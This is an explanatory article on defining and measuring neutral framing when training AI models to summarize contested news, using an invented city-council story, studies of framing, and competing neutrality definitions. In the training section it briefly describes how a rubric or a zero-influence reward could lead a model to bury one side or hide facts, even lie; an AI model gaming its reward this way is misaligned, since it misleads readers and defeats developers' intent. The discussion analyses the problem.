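# Training AI models to summarize contested news with neutral framing: definitions, rubrics and tests

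## What framing is, and why every news summary has some

In communication research, framing means selecting some aspects of an event and emphasizing them in a way that suggests what the problem is, who caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. Journalists frame whenever they write a headline. Language models now do it too, when web browsers and search tools use them to summarize news for millions of people who may never open the original article. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) found that such summaries change the framing of their sources, mostly by toning it down.

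A developer who wants a model to summarize disputed news neutrally needs a written definition of neutral framing to train and test the model against. This definition, called a neutrality target, is hard to write because a summary leaves out most of the story, whether a person or a model writes it, and choosing what to leave out frames the story.

### Entman's definition

Many researchers start from *Framing*, a short article by the political communication scholar Robert Entman (1993). He wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make ..." in a text, in a way that promotes a particular reading. Salient here means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A writer can make a fact more salient by putting it early, repeating it, or tying it to a symbol the audience already knows.

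A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American coverage of foreign affairs. Coverage that used this frame presented certain civil wars as problems, blamed them on communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side. One sentence can do several of these things, though many do none, and a text need not do all four.

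What a news report leaves out frames the story as much as what it includes. Entman observed that American coverage before the 1991 Gulf War offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war now, or sanctions now with war likely later. Reporters presented facts and arguments for each, so the coverage looked contested. But they left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, because leading American politicians had tacitly agreed not to argue for it. A summarizer that balanced the two remedies perfectly would still have omitted negotiation.

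Entman concluded that reporters can follow every rule of "objective" journalism and still convey one dominant frame. Scattering a few opposing facts through a story does not challenge that frame. He proposed instead that reporters make two or more interpretations equally accessible to an inattentive, poorly informed reader. A closing sentence saying that critics disagree falls well short of this standard.

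A text can contain a frame without influencing its readers, who bring beliefs of their own. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were also small in the more realistic studies, where people saw competing frames. Someone who reads only one AI summary sees no competing frame unless the summary includes one, so the medium-sized estimate is probably the better guide to how framing affects that reader.

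### Same fact, different words; same event, different facts

Equivalence framing means describing the same fact in different ways. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's disease problem, 72 percent of subjects chose a programme described as saving 200 of 600 people, but only 22 percent chose the same programme when it was described as leaving 400 to die.

Emphasis framing stresses different facts or considerations. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) illustrates it with two warnings about smoking, one about the smoker's health and one about the effect of second-hand smoke on the family. Both can be true, and neither rewords the other. In the best-known news experiment of this kind, from 1997, Nelson, Oxley and Clawson gave people one of two versions of a local news story about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally. People who read the version that treated the rally as a free-speech issue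 showed more tolerance for the Klan than those who read the version that treated it as a threat to public order.

News framing is mostly a matter of emphasis. Two reporters at the same event rarely write the same content in different words; they stress different parts of what happened. Lecheler and de Vreese (2019), in *News Framing Effects*, point out that reversing the wording of a question, such as from lives saved to lives lost, fits poorly with the complexity of political communication. They also place some common journalistic frames between rewording and emphasis. A reporter can tell a budget story as a fight between parties or as a matter of household costs, using much the same information.

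Some researchers think "framing" should not cover all this. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as We Know it*, call Entman's definition too loose to have practical value and want the field to refocus on equivalence framing. They argue that if two texts contain different facts, a reader may change their mind because of the strength of the facts rather than the presentation, and then "framing" is just another word for persuasion. Lecheler and de Vreese reply that the narrow definition would exclude most of what journalists do.

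The objection is a good one for experiments, because the free-speech readers may simply have met a better argument. It matters less for a summarizer, because the developer still has to decide which facts to include, whatever that decision is called. But it does matter when testing a summarizer, because a shift in readers' opinions does not show that a summary was slanted, in the sense of consistently favouring one political side.

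### An invented story: the council vote

The following story is invented. A city council votes 7 to 4 to stop helping federal immigration officers. Supporters of the measure rally outside city hall during the vote, the rally turns violent, and police clear the square. Eleven protesters and three police officers are hurt. Police blame the protesters, the organisers blame the police, and no footage shows who started it. A study of 12 cities found no change in crime after such votes. The police union predicts a rise in crime.

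A left-leaning outlet reports it like this:

> *Council stands by immigrant families as police clear rally*
>
> The city council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to stop helping federal agents round up immigrants. A study of 12 cities found no change in crime after such votes. Outside city hall, police charged a peaceful crowd, organisers said, and eleven protesters were hurt. "People can now report a crime without fearing deportation," one organiser said. The police union opposed the measure.

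A second report is in the style of a wire service, an agency that sells the same copy to outlets of every leaning:

> *Council votes 7-4 to end help for immigration officers; 14 hurt at rally*
>
> The city council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to stop helping federal immigration officers. Fourteen people, including three police officers, were hurt when a rally outside turned violent. Police said protesters threw bottles first. Organisers said officers charged without warning. The police union predicted a rise in crime. A study of 12 cities found no change in crime after such votes.

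And a right-leaning outlet:

> *Three officers hurt as council votes to shield illegal immigrants*
>
> Three police officers were hurt on Tuesday when a pro-sanctuary protest turned violent outside city hall. Protesters pelted officers with bottles, police said. Inside, the council voted 7 to 4 to stop cooperating with federal immigration enforcement. Crime will rise, the police union warned. "We have just told criminals that this city will look the other way," its president said.

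None of the three contains a factual error. The first presents fear of deportation as the problem and the vote as the remedy, while the third presents disorder as the problem and the vote as something that will make it worse.

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022), in *NeuS*, gathered 3,564 such sets of real news reports from AllSides, a website that puts left, centre and right reports of one event side by side. They used the site's expert-written summaries as the neutral versions for a model to learn from. They caution that "center" does not mean free of bias. The wire report above, for example, gives the union's argument against the measure but doesn't explain why seven members voted yes.

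### The choices a summarizer makes

A thirty-word summary of the council story has room for the vote and perhaps two other facts, so the summarizer has to choose which ones to keep. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how 13 models make this kind of choice by having them summarize the same documents at lengths from 10 to 200 words and tracking which questions a reader could still answer from each summary. Repeated runs of one model kept largely the same claims, with agreement of about 0.75 to 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In summaries of medical trials, the condition being treated appeared even at ten words, while the trial's design and the statistical significance of its results mostly appeared at 100 words or more.

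Those priorities matched the ratings of 18 human experts only weakly, and asking a model what mattered did not reveal what it would keep in a summary. The models date from 2024 or earlier and were summarizing scientific writing and meeting transcripts, so the pattern may not hold for news. If it does, the details that let a reader judge the 12-city study would be among the first that models leave out.

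The order of facts also frames a story. The wire report and the right-leaning one share most of their facts, but the right-leaning one puts the injured officers first and the vote third, so the vote reads as background to a riot.

Framing also depends on who gets quoted. The left-leaning outlet quotes an organiser and the right-leaning one quotes the union president, and each gives a different cause and remedy. A summarizer inherits whatever sources its input relied on. *Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) compared American television coverage of killings by police with the statements that six police departments had released about the same incidents. Where the police statement was vaguer about who did what, the coverage tended to be vaguer too. This correlation held among incidents within the same department, although a confusing incident could have made both the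 statement and the coverage vague.

Word choices carry judgements as well. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (Sobhy, 2026) contrasts the headline "Migrants are invading" with "Migrants are arriving". In one of the AllSides sets, about a fatal shooting in Portland, the left-leaning headline used "suspect" and "protester" where the right-leaning one used "gunman" and "victim". Loaded wording carries a judgement that one side would reject, when a plainer term is available. "Round up" and "shield illegal immigrants" in the council reports are also loaded. Sometimes, though, no plainer term is available. Entman noted that once a term such as "affirmative action" has become standard, a writer who avoids it risks losing credibility or not being understood.

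The last choice is whether to state a cause, and here the evidence is unusually precise. Moreno-Medina and colleagues took "a police officer killed a man" as their baseline and counted four constructions that blur it:

- the passive ("a man was killed by a police officer")
- the passive with nobody named ("a man was killed")
- a noun in place of the verb ("deadly officer-involved shooting")
- a verb that needs no cause ("a man dies")

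At least one of these appeared in 35.6 percent of stories about police killings, compared with 28.8 percent of stories about civilian homicides with an identified suspect. The gap was wider in the first sentence, which a summarizer is perhaps most likely to keep. In an experiment with 2,402 people, readers of the blurred versions held the officer less responsible and were less inclined to demand penalties, most clearly when the story mentioned no weapon.

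A summary should name the actor when the actor is known, because leaving out a known cause protects someone. When the cause is unknown, supplying one is a factual error. All three council reports correctly describe people who "were hurt" without naming who hurt them, because nobody has established who did.

### True sentences, slanted summary

One summary of the council story reads, "The council voted 7 to 4 to stop helping federal immigration officers. A rally outside turned violent, and three police officers were hurt. The police union expects crime to rise." Another reads, "The council voted 7 to 4 to stop helping federal immigration officers. A rally outside turned violent, and eleven protesters were hurt. A study of 12 cities found no change in crime after such votes."

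Every sentence in both summaries is true, and neither summary contains a loaded word. But the first will probably lead readers to think the vote is dangerous, and the second will probably lead them to think it is harmless. This is selection bias, the slant that comes from which true facts a writer includes. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, writes in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) that there are "plenty of ways to be deceptive using only true facts", so neutrality can't be defined by accuracy alone.

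Removing charged words doesn't remove framing through selection either. Sobhy scored wording and selection separately in 902,111 headlines from 25 French outlets. Outlets that stood out on one tended to stand out on the other, but the relationship left nearly half the variation between outlets unexplained. An outlet can use calm wording and still devote much of its coverage to crime. Language models labeled the headlines and flagged charged wording more readily than human readers did, so Sobhy's overall rates deserve some caution. The separation between wording and selection seems more reliable, because a much simpler classifier also found it.

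A council summary that included every fact would still involve choices. The union's forecast and the 12-city study are different kinds of evidence, and whoever writes the summary has to decide whether to give them equal space.

### How a written standard becomes model behaviour

A neutrality target is a document, and there are two main ways to make a model follow it. The easier one is a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation, such as "attribute each disputed claim to whoever makes it". The prompt doesn't change the model itself, so the behaviour usually stops if the developer removes it.

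Training adjusts the billions of internal numbers that determine which words the model produces. Before training, the developer turns the target into a rubric, a list of criteria with scoring instructions. A rubric for the council story might give one point for including both accounts of how the violence began and another for avoiding loaded wording. A grader then applies the rubric. People can do this, but they are slow and expensive, so the grader is often a second language model, known as a model grader.

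In reinforcement learning, the model writes several summaries of the same story and the grader scores each one. The score becomes the reward, the number that training pushes the model to increase. If four summaries earn 1, 2, 2 and 3 points, the training software makes the model a little more likely to write like the 3-point summary and a little less likely to write like the 1-point summary. It repeats this process many thousands of times with different stories.

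When a quality is easier to recognise than to score, developers collect preference pairs by asking raters to pick the fairer of two summaries of the same story. They can train the summarizer directly on these choices, or train a separate model to predict the choices and use its predictions as the reward. Chatbot developers have long used human ratings in this way to make their models more helpful.

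In every version, the training raises the number, whether or not the number measures what the developer meant. Stray gives the example of a developer who wants a model that never influences elections, and so trains it to leave users' voting intentions unchanged. This safe-sounding training would favour hiding important information, or even lying, whenever a good argument might have changed someone's mind. The council rubric has a similar but smaller flaw. A summary that opens with the police account and puts the organisers' denial in its final clause earns the full point because it includes both accounts.

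## Choosing a definition of neutrality

A summary that buried the organisers' denial scored well under the council rubric because nobody had decided what neutrality requires. Neutrality could depend on the wording, the space each side gets, or how readers react. A team can choose from at least seven definitions, which often lead to different judgments of the same text.

### No loaded wording

Under the simplest definition, a summary is neutral if it contains no loaded wording. Fortune (2025) reported that the AI company Anthropic's standing instructions to its Claude models include using neutral terminology. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) uses a looser version, scoring news summaries by the percentage of sentences that an automatic classifier labels neutral in tone.

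This definition catches "round up" and "shield illegal immigrants". It misses selection bias, since both all-true council summaries would pass. Milder words may not win over sceptical readers either. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had a model soften the charged words in ten opinion headlines from the left-leaning broadcaster MSNBC, so that "attack" became "criticism". The 176 Republicans in the experiment found the softened headlines no more trustworthy or complete than the originals, and were no more open to the views in them.

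In a second experiment, the model could rewrite the whole headline, and conservatives' ratings rose on all three questions without a backlash from liberals. But the prompt asked for a conservative communication style, so the gain may come from tailoring the headlines to those readers.

### Equal space for each side

Under an equal-share definition, a checker counts the words or sentences that each side gets, and the summary passes if the counts match. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) formalizes this rule by giving each of *r* groups a share of 1/*r*, whatever the source contains. Huang and colleagues label every sentence left, right or centre and measure the gap between the largest share and the smallest.

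Anyone can verify such a count. But when one side has better evidence, giving both sides equal space produces false balance, which means presenting them as evenly supported when they aren't. Giving the union's forecast as much room as the 12-city study would do this. Critics made a similar complaint about the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 required American broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues. According to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, many people also believe the doctrine led broadcasters to avoid controversy altogether.

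### Due weight

Due weight gives each position space in proportion to its support, by some stated measure. Its best-known user is Wikipedia. The Signpost (2025), the encyclopedia's community newspaper, describes its neutrality policy as a proportional summary of the best available sources rather than an ideal of balance.

*Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* defines ratio fairness, a standard that a program can check. Each perspective's share of the summary must match its share of the source. For three left-leaning articles and one right-leaning article, this requires a split of 75 to 25. Equal space would require 50 to 50, so no summary can meet both standards. Huang and colleagues point out this trade-off, and none of the three model families they tested scored high on all five of their fairness measures.

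Due weight keeps a fringe view from taking up half the summary, but the result depends on how support is measured. Under ratio fairness, if a search tool happened to retrieve nine left-leaning reports and one right-leaning report, the summary would have to be 90 percent left-leaning. Polls, expert opinion and strength of evidence would each give a different split.

### Fidelity to the source's own frame

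A summary is faithful in this sense if a reader would take the same problem, cause, judgement and remedy from it as from the original. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) makes preserving an article's moral framing a goal of news summarization. *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025), an entry in a contest on how news portrays people and organisations, includes prompts for both approaches, one for a factual and neutral tone and one with the instruction to "mirror the language and implicit bias of the article itself".

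To test fidelity, a checker labels the source and the summary separately and counts the mismatches. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) did this for interviews and product reviews, labeling each positive, neutral or negative. Most of the models it tested, which are now old, changed the label in about 15 percent of cases, and one did so in 34.5 percent. A summarizer can also add its own frame. In an example from *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), a model wrote that South Africa had been "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products, an evaluative angle missing from the human-written summary of the same article.

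Someone who asks what an editorial argues should get that argument. But a faithful summary of the right-leaning council report would open with the injured officers and pass its slant on to the reader. The AI browsers that tone down their sources would fail a test of faithfulness, though toning down would score well under several of the other definitions.

### Symmetry

To test for symmetry, a team swaps the sides in a story, keeps everything else the same and compares the model's summaries. For the council story, the team writes a second version in which the council votes 7 to 4 to *start* helping federal officers and an immigrants' group predicts harm. The model fails if it writes that the police union "claimed" but the immigrants' group "warned".

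*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) calls this "uniform neutrality". The term also covers giving the same answer to users in liberal and conservative states. Anthropic scores Claude's even-handedness with mirror-image prompts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) also pairs its editorial standards, written by senior experts, with substitution tests.

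People who disagree about what makes a good summary can still agree that double standards are wrong. But a model that refuses to summarize either story is perfectly symmetric, and so is one that opens every protest story with the injuries. Symmetry also can't be judged from a single summary, and real events rarely have exact counterparts. If good studies found that crime rose after one kind of vote and stayed flat after the other, accurate summaries of the two stories should differ.

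### No effect on readers' opinions

A team can randomly assign people to read a summary or not, then ask both groups what they think about the issue. The summary passes as neutral if the two groups' answers don't differ. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, ran such an experiment with 2,004 people and mock search pages on four debated topics. People who saw an AI summary moved towards its stance, so those summaries would fail. Anthropic has partly adopted the aim of leaving readers' opinions unchanged. It trained Claude to avoid swaying users on "high-stakes political questions", according to Fortune.

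The test can detect slant that no word count would find, but it rewards hiding facts such as the 12-city finding. Stray saw the same flaw in training for zero influence, and compares it to an older problem in AI safety, where a robot that loses points for any change to its surroundings will also try to stop people from changing them.

This definition is a poor measure of fairness. Of two AI voter guides, the first would fail it and the second would pass, though neither appears to have been unfair. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes the first, a chatbot tested on 2,474 voters in California and Texas. Users rated it unbiased, but it changed their voting intentions. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* adds that the candidates they chose matched their policy preferences better than did the candidates chosen by voters who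 used their own preferred sources. The second, a chatbot tested in *BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher, 2025), improved Californians' knowledge of ballot measures with no clear effect on how they voted.

### Approval by both sides: maximum equal approval

Stray also rejects "objectivity" as a target, because a model can't use it to decide which true facts matter most. Google Maps shows different borders in different countries, since no fact about the terrain determines whose border is right. Stray argues that asking people to rate objectivity would produce poor training data because the concept is too incoherent to guide them.

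Stray's alternative is to ask people on each side whether a text fairly represents their view, among others. They can approve a text even if they would have written it differently. The best text is one that as many people as possible on each side approve, with equal approval rates across the sides. Stray calls this standard maximum equal approval and presents it as a way to quantify Wikipedia's policy. It draws on the policy's aim that all major participants in a dispute can agree that the text presents their views accurately, rather than on due weight.

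Suppose readers rate three summaries of the council story:

| Summary | Left approves | Right approves | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40 points |
| Y | 60% | 58% | 59% | 2 points |
| Z | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

A developer who rewards average approval gets X, which most of the right rejects. Rewarding the smallest gap in approval between left and right instead produces Z, which hardly anyone likes.

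*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both results with a two-step rule. The first step discards a summary if another has higher approval on one side and no lower approval on the other. This removes Z, because Y has higher approval on both sides. X and Y both stay, because X does better on the left and Y does better on the right. The remaining summaries form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The second step picks the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval scores, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, which is Y.

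The choice of gap measure can matter when there are only a few candidates, as in reinforcement learning. For example, one summary might have 80 percent approval on the left and 55 percent on the right, while another has 54 and 56 percent. Both are on the frontier. Minimizing the gap selects the second summary, which gives up 26 points on the left to gain one on the right. Stray and colleagues also consider maximizing approval on the less satisfied side, which selects the first. The choice made little difference in their data, but maximizing the lower approval looks safer for training.

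*Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025) set out a plan to build a model on this principle, test it with users and release an automated evaluation. The 2026 study was the first large test. The researchers took 200 questions from Reddit posts on 20 divisive American issues and collected eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of different models. The researchers prompted GPT 5.4 to write the other three, one favoring each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph per side. 7,434 Americans each rated four answers, which the researchers scored from 0 to 1.

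The balanced answers had an average approval of 0.68 from the more conservative side of each issue and 0.69 from the more liberal side. GPT's default answers scored 0.60 and 0.72. Under maximum equal approval, the balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other type of answer won more than three. Approval fell by less than 10 percent on average when people read a balanced answer instead of one written for their own side, although conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent on abortion. "There are not two sides of this coin", one participant complained about a balanced answer on school vouchers.

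Those figures come from ratings of the statement "I approve of this AI response", which differs slightly from Stray's original question. When participants rated whether the answer was fair, the average loss was 2 percent or less. For news summaries, the question should probably be about fairness, since a reader can dislike a summary and still think it's fair. The study tested answers to opinion questions, with only eight candidate answers per question, so it doesn't show how well the rule works for news or how high approval could go.

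### Objections to maximum equal approval

Someone has to decide which groups count as sides. Some residents might want the city to help federal officers only with people convicted of violent crimes, which is neither side's position in the council story. Stray and colleagues suggest identifying the sides from the distribution of public opinion. Their method would use a chosen number of sides, *k*, and guarantee representation to any like-minded group making up at least 1/*k* of the population. If 15 percent of residents hold the middle position, they have that guarantee when *k* is 7 but not when it is 6. The choice of *k* therefore determines whose approval counts. Stray thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit.

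Others object that equal treatment preserves an unequal status quo when one side has more power. Stray and colleagues reply that the rule already gives a small group as much say as a large one, and that people often dispute which side has more power.

The approval rule is harder to defend when one side rejects a fact. Suppose a summary that states the 12-city finding plainly gets 75 percent approval on the left and 45 percent on the right. Adding "critics dispute the study" changes this to 61 and 59. The rule favors the second version even if no critic has found anything wrong with the study. Stray and colleagues expect the standard to encourage accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. They also suspect that most factual disputes are really about which sources to trust. They leave both the prediction and factual questions to future work. The 2025 plan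 included questions with a well-established factual answer, but the published study used only questions about values, so this objection remains untested. A developer could discard inaccurate summaries first and apply the approval rule to the rest.

Raters also can't object to the omission of a fact they have never heard of. Participants in the 2026 study saw only the answer, and a left-leaning reader who doesn't know about the 12-city study won't notice that an answer omits it. Showing raters the source articles first would help. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* also argues that the typical rater lacks the background to judge whether an answer about a topic such as Iranian nuclear negotiations gives the strongest version of each argument. Forum AI is a company that evaluates AI with experts, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about background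 knowledge is sound.

### Is neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI system can be fully neutral. Valuing neutrality means favouring tolerance and civility over other values. The midpoint between left and right is a political position, and staying silent helps whichever side is stronger. No one can fully observe a system's intentions or predict its effects. People with political views produce the training data and ratings, and a model that is neutral on average can still give slanted individual answers.

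"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" concludes that developers should approximate neutrality, and describes eight ways to do it. A model can refuse to answer, avoid the question, present all reasonable views or label its own slant. A whole system can treat all users alike, mirror each user's politics or disclose its known biases. The eighth option is a market of models with different biases. Each option has a drawback. Presenting all reasonable views is the obvious choice for a summarizer, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable.

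The midpoint argument is weaker for summaries than for opinions. Fisher and colleagues cite *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010), which describes a state supplying some good to two citizens who want −4 and 6 units. Supplying 1 unit leaves both equally far from what they want. If a third citizen wants 1 unit, no amount is equally far from all three. Supplying 1,000 units would come close to treating them alike, but nobody wants that, just as nobody wants summary Z. But a summary can describe several positions instead of picking one point on the line. If it reports that some residents want full cooperation, some want none and some want it only for violent offenders, all three groups might call it fair.

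The argument about silence is stronger. Iwasa repeats an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which a father who refuses to intervene in his children's quarrel lets the stronger one win. Similarly, if a summarizer leaves out both accounts of how the violence began, readers will fall back on what they have already heard, which may well be the police statement.

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a more general reason for doubt. Whether an act is neutral depends on the baseline used to judge it, and Raz saw no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another. Language models have this problem in practice. *Clash of Languages* (2026) locates a neutral point between the passages a model writes for and against a position, and finds that this point shifts with the language of the prompt.

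Fisher and colleagues support approximation by quoting Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Iwasa reads the same book as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality. Raz's remark helps a developer only once there is a baseline to measure from. A summary can then fully achieve some forms of neutrality, such as giving two sides exactly equal space or winning equal approval from both. But *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) notes that the philosopher John Rawls called neutrality of effect "undoubtedly impossible". So the impossibility argument rules out a summary that is neutral by every standard, and a developer who claims approximate neutrality should say which standard they mean.

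### Applying the definitions to three summaries

A team still has to choose a definition of neutrality even if its prompt combines several. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) gave model graders an eight-part definition that included proportional coverage and non-judgemental language. When the researchers deleted the definition and had each model regrade 200 articles, 86.25 percent of the labels did not change. The graders apparently relied mostly on their own standard of neutrality. A team should therefore test its definition on cases that rival definitions would label differently.

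Suppose a user asks for a summary of the right-leaning council report, and the model can also read the other two reports. It might write any of these:

- **Riot summary:** "Three police officers were hurt when a protest outside city hall turned violent. The council voted 7 to 4 to stop helping federal immigration officers. The police union expects crime to rise."
- **Two-views summary:** "The council voted 7 to 4 to stop helping federal immigration officers. Supporters say immigrants can now report crime without fear. The police union says that crime will now rise."
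- **Study summary:** "The council voted 7 to 4 to stop helping federal immigration officers. A study of 12 cities found no change in crime after such votes, though the police union predicts a rise."

The table's verdicts on approval and opinions are guesses that only a survey could confirm. The two-views summary probably does well on both partly because it leaves out the study.

| Definition | Riot summary | Two-views summary | Study summary |
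|---|---|---|---|
| No loaded wording | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Equal space | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Due weight, measured by evidence | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Fidelity to the right-leaning report | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Symmetry | Needs a mirror-image story | Needs a mirror-image story | Needs a mirror-image story |
| Maximum equal approval (best of the three) | Probably fail | Probably pass | Probably fail |
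| No effect on opinions | Probably fail | Probably pass | Probably fail |

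## Measuring frames and slant in news text

A developer who has chosen a definition of neutrality still needs a way to tell whether a summary meets it. Communication researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. In content analysis, people called coders read news stories and record what they find, following written instructions called a codebook. A good procedure is reliable, meaning that different coders get the same result from the same text, and valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Many ways of measuring frames have only one of these qualities.

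### Yes/no questions about common frames

Semetko and Valkenburg (2000), in *Framing European Politics*, studied Dutch newspapers and television in the weeks around a European summit in Amsterdam in 1997. Four coders answered 20 yes/no questions about each of roughly 2,600 stories that touched on politics or on issues such as crime and immigration. Each question belonged to one of five frames that turn up in news on almost any subject:

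| Frame | One of its questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Does the story hold some level of government responsible for the problem? | 0.50 |
| Conflict | Does one side reproach another? | 0.39 |
| Economic consequences | Does it mention financial gains or losses? | 0.18 |
| Human interest | Does it put a human face on the issue? | 0.17 |
| Morality | Does it contain a moral message? | 0.02 |

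A story's score for a frame is the share of that frame's questions answered yes, so two out of three gives 0.67. Before scoring, Semetko and Valkenburg ran a factor analysis, which checks whether questions meant to measure the same thing tend to get the same answers. They dropped two questions that didn't fit, one about winners and losers and one about whether the problem needs urgent action.

These scores don't measure slant. The three conflict questions ask whether a story reports disagreement, whether one side reproaches another, and whether it refers to two or more sides. All three council reports would probably score 1 on conflict, although they lean in different directions. A developer who trained a summarizer to lower its conflict score would teach it to leave out the dispute over who started the violence.

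In a check of 100 stories, the coders agreed on 92 to 100 percent of their answers, depending on the question. For the morality questions, high agreement is weak evidence of careful coding because only about 2 percent of the answers were yes. A coder who answered no every time, without reading the stories, would have agreed with a careful colleague on nearly every story.

### Agreement corrected for chance

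Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this kind of empty agreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed between coders and *D*ₑ is the disagreement to expect if chance alone had matched labels to texts.

Suppose two coders each label ten summaries as slanted or not slanted. They agree that one summary is slanted and seven are not, and they disagree on the other two. They therefore agree on 80 percent of the summaries, so *D*ₒ is 0.2. *D*ₑ is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 20, without replacement, differ. Four of the labels are "slanted" (two from the summary both coders called slanted and one from each disagreement) and 16 are "not slanted", so *D*ₑ is 2 × 4 × 16 / (20 × 19), or about 0.337. Alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.337, or about 0.41.

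Alpha is so much lower than the raw agreement because slant is rare in this set. Seven of the eight agreements are about summaries in which neither coder saw a problem. Only three summaries struck anyone as slanted, and the coders agreed on just one of those. The same 80 percent can hide very different levels of skill:

| Both say "slanted" | Both say "not" | Split | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
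| 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 80% | 0.41 |
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 80% | −0.06 |

In the last row the coders never agree that anything is slanted, and alpha falls slightly below chance.

Ten texts are also far too few. If the coders had agreed that one of the two disputed summaries was slanted, alpha would have risen from 0.41 to 0.75. A developer who wants to know whether people can recognise slant should therefore test them on many texts, including plenty that are likely to be slanted. Publishing the counts next to alpha also helps, because alpha depends on how common the label is.

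### Coding the parts of a frame

Coders who agree with each other can still be making the same mistake. Matthes and Kohring (2008), in *The Content Analysis of Media Frames*, warn that coders who have learned a list of frames tend to fit every article into one of them, so the results reflect the researchers' frames rather than the media's. A fixed list also misses any frame that emerges later.

Their solution is to keep frames out of the codebook. Coders record the separate elements of Entman's definition (problem, cause, judgement and remedy), and a computer looks for combinations that recur. They demonstrated this on 1,000 *New York Times* articles about biotechnology:

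1. Coders recorded each article's topic and main actor (the problem), who got credit for benefits or blame for risks (the cause), and which benefits and risks it mentioned (the judgement). The data had nothing on remedies, so an overall verdict for or against biotechnology stood in for them.
2. Matthes and Kohring turned the answers into yes/no variables and kept those that applied to more than 5 percent of articles.
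3. A clustering program started with every article on its own and repeatedly merged the groups that were most alike.
4. They stopped when the next merger would have made the groups too mixed. For 1992 to 1996, going from four groups to three raised the program's measure of mixture by 105 points, but going from three to two raised it by 210. They kept three.

The largest of the three groups contained 38 percent of the articles. Business was the main actor in 92 percent of them and 71 percent judged biotechnology favourably, so Matthes and Kohring named this frame "Economic Prospect". For 1997 to 2001 they found six groups, including a new, negative frame about genetically modified food. The method doesn't always produce a recognisable frame. The largest group in the later period contained hardly any causes or judgements, and Matthes and Kohring found it hard to interpret.

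Clusters describe a body of coverage, so they can't be used to grade one summary. The separate elements can. The three council reports might be coded like this:

| Element | Left-leaning report | Wire report | Right-leaning report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Fear of deportation | Violence at the rally | Crime and disorder |
| Blame for the violence | Police | Disputed | Protesters |
| Judgement of the vote | Favourable | None | Unfavourable |
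| Remedy | The vote itself | None | None stated |

A grader could fill in the same rows for a summary and its source and see where the two differ. A single label such as "right-leaning" would not show those differences. Graders can also agree more easily on a row than on a whole frame. The two American coders in the biotechnology study reached an average agreement of 0.80, although that check covered only ten articles.

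### Categories that fit any issue

To compare how news stories frame immigration and smoking, researchers need categories that fit both. Boydstun, Card and colleagues wrote the Policy Frames Codebook for this purpose (*Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues*, 2014). It has 14 categories, such as economics, morality, fairness, security and quality of life, plus "other". They revised the list repeatedly after trying it on newspaper stories, television, blogs and tweets. In the end, coders chose "other" as the main category for no more than 1.5 percent of stories on any of three issues.

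A category identifies the kind of consideration a text raises, but not the side it helps. The morality category, for example, covers both the argument that a country should take in people in need and the argument that immigrants weaken a society's morals. Boydstun and colleagues therefore have coders record tone separately. For immigration, the coder decides whether the article would please or upset immigrants' advocates, and marks it neutral if it would do both about equally or takes no side. This resembles half of Stray's approval test, except that a coder guesses how one side would react instead of asking people on that side.

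An article's measured tone depends on whose reaction counts. Boydstun and colleagues give the example of an article that praises legal immigrants by contrasting them with undocumented ones. The article is neutral under their definition, but it would be negative if they judged tone from the standpoint of undocumented immigrants.

In *The Media Frames Corpus* (2015), Card, Boydstun and colleagues applied the 14 categories to thousands of articles about immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage from 13 American newspapers. Nineteen undergraduates chose a primary frame for each article and highlighted every passage that evoked a category. Two of them agreed on all the economic passages in an editorial about immigration and jobs, but one labeled the opening paragraph as policy and the other as public opinion.

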